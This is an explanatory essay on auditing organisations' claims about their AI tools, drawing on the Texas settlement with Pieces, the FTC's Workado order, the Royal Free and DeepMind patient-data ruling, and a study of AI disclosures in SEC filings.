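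The Texas Attorney General's Office opened its press release by saying it had found that Pieces "made deceptive claims". Further down, it said only that the claims were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". Accountability bodies frame their work too, and this one put its stronger wording first. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the agreement imposed no financial penalty. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. Neither the press release nor the coverage gives a rate measured by the state, so outsiders can't tell how far off the advertised figure was, if it was off at all.

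The figure would have been hard to support. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe hallucination, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To establish a rate below 1 in 100,000 this way, they would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination.

The figure is also unclear, because "1 per 100,000" has no unit. Severe hallucinations would be extremely rare if the company counted summaries, but if it counted words, the same rate would mean one in every 500 summaries of 200 words.

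The Texas Attorney General's settlement with the AI company Pieces addresses deceptive accuracy claims well. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must either define any accuracy measure it advertises and disclose how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.

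The FTC had stronger evidence against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose content found 53 percent accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had fitted its model only to academic writing, where it may have done better. But Workado had marketed the tool for ordinary web content, so general-purpose content was the right test material. The FTC later finalised an order that bars Workado from advertising its detection tools' accuracy without reliable evidence.

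### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In February 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, announced that it was building an app called Streams with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The app would alert clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind said it was not using AI in the app for the moment. The announcement did not mention that the company's contractors already held identifiable records on a vast number of patients. *New Scientist* revealed this in April.

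Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, set the public statements beside the documents.

| What the parties said publicly | What the documents allowed or planned |
|---|---|
| The data was for managing kidney injury | The 2015 agreement also allowed tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems" |
| No AI for now | The agreement did not restrict the use of AI on the data |
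| The project was an app for direct care | A memorandum, released after a freedom of information request, discussed predicting deaths and readmissions and managing beds |

These documents don't prove the public statements were false. A contract can permit things that nobody does, and Powles and Hodson did not show that DeepMind had run AI on the records. They argued that patients had only a press statement to rely on, because nothing in the agreement would have stopped the company from doing so later.

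The claim of "direct care" was easier to test. British rules let hospitals assume a patient's consent when they share records to treat that patient, so the hospital was in effect claiming that the transfer served the care of every patient in the dataset. But the Royal Free itself said that kidney injury affected more than one in six inpatients. The dataset went back over five years and included people who had come in with broken bones and never returned.

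The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, rejected the claim in July 2017. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) states that the hospital broke the law when it shared the records of about 1.6 million patients without adequately informing them. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the hospital had also failed to show that it needed to share so many. The ICO could have fined the hospital up to £500,000 but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to make changes, including an independent audit of the trial.

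The Information Commissioner ruled against the hospital, not DeepMind. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* calls the company's involvement largely a "red herring", because most of the criticisms would have applied if the hospital had built the app alone. In DeepMind's own response, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) also defended the company, saying that the hospital had controlled the data throughout. But they admitted that DeepMind should have publicised the work when it began and that the first agreement should have been more detailed. DeepMind published its later contracts with hospitals, so outsiders could make the comparison without a freedom of information request.

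The only outside check before the transfer was a security form that DeepMind filled in about itself. Officials reviewed it after the transfer had begun, and it did not cover whether the hospital should be sharing the records.

### What different audiences hear

Comparing what a deployer tells different audiences needs no special powers if the statements are public.

| Deployer | What one audience heard | What another heard |
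|---|---|---|
| New York City's technology office | Website visitors: the city was using technology to track agencies' performance in real time | Auditors: MyCity was never meant to do this |
| New York City's technology office | Auditors: nothing justified spending money on a digital wallet for benefits | Budget officials: a request for wallet funding in two successive years |
| DeepMind | Patients: an app for kidney injury | A festival audience in September 2016: a business that would "radically transform the NHS" |

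A mismatch between two statements doesn't show which is true, or even that one is false. DeepMind could have been building a small app while hoping for much more.

The same caution applies to what firms tell investors. Suppose an insurer tells shareholders that AI cut its nursing-home costs by 5 percent, and tells patients that AI plays no part in coverage decisions. Both statements could be true if the savings came from catching duplicate bills. The claim to shareholders could also be exaggerated, as in the AI-washing cases. Either way, the apparent contradiction is a reason to request the calculation behind the 5 percent.

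Useful statements can be hard to find in investor documents. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) searched 33,064 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025, and found 26,279 passages about AI. A language model then classified each passage by whether it described AI the company was already using, which Karasan calls operational disclosure. A passage had to identify the company or one of its units, the technology and its application, so a plan to use AI did not count.

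| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Passages on AI in use, per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share of AI passages describing use | 25.8% | 13.5% |

Companies described actual use more than three times as often as before, but they wrote so much else about AI that these descriptions' share of the total fell by about half. Karasan calls them "diluted, not displaced". Most of the added text was general or unclear, not about plans or pilots. It could be padding, but it also includes risk warnings that investors need.

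The model missed almost half of the passages that described use, so Karasan corrected its totals with a hand-checked sample of 1,000 passages. That correction depends on the sample's labels, some of which Karasan changed after an AI-assisted review, and Karasan did not measure whether independent readers would agree on them. Karasan also did not compare the filings with public announcements or check whether companies used the AI they described. The study mainly shows how much an auditor has to read, since only about one in seven AI passages in recent filings makes a definite statement of use that can be compared with a press release.

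### Delay, secrecy and candour

Compelled disclosure is slow. The Senate inquiry into UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers took 17 months from opening to report. The ICO ruled on the Royal Free 14 months after the *New Scientist* article, and by then the parties had replaced the agreement in question. An AI company may retire the model under investigation even sooner. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring deployers to keep logs, old versions and the evidence behind their claims, as the FTC required of Workado for its accuracy claims. Keeping these records is far less burdensome than disclosing them, and would let an auditor test the claims even two years later.

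Trade secrets and patients' privacy are obstacles, but few of the tests require publishing trade secrets or patient records. The Texas settlement lets Pieces keep its method out of its advertising if an independent auditor's findings support the claim. In the hypothetical hospital, the auditor could choose the cases for blind review, have the hospital's own nurses judge them, and publish only the totals. Patients' notes would stay in the hospital, though the auditor would have to prevent the hospital from swapping out awkward cases.

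The objection about candour is harder to answer, because Pieces got into trouble partly for publishing a number. A competitor that only called its software "highly accurate" would have given the state much less to check. Pieces must explain an accuracy measure only if it advertises one, so it could avoid that duty by describing its accuracy without numbers. The settlement separately requires Pieces to tell customers about known risks and limitations, whether or not it advertises a number, but this requirement doesn't bind other companies. HIPAA Journal quotes Pieces as saying that it signed to show "leadership, transparency, and collaboration", but a competitor that reads the attorney general's press release might decide not to publish a number.

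Government auditors can also give agencies a reason not to measure errors. New York City's technology office had reviewed 48 questions that its chatbot should have answered and recorded that the chatbot failed to answer 23. The city's auditors quoted this record in their criticism. The state prisons department had no error rate for its phone monitoring, so the state's auditors had no such figure to quote, though they criticised the department for not measuring errors. Auditors who want agencies to keep these records should treat a missing error rate as a more serious fault than a high one.
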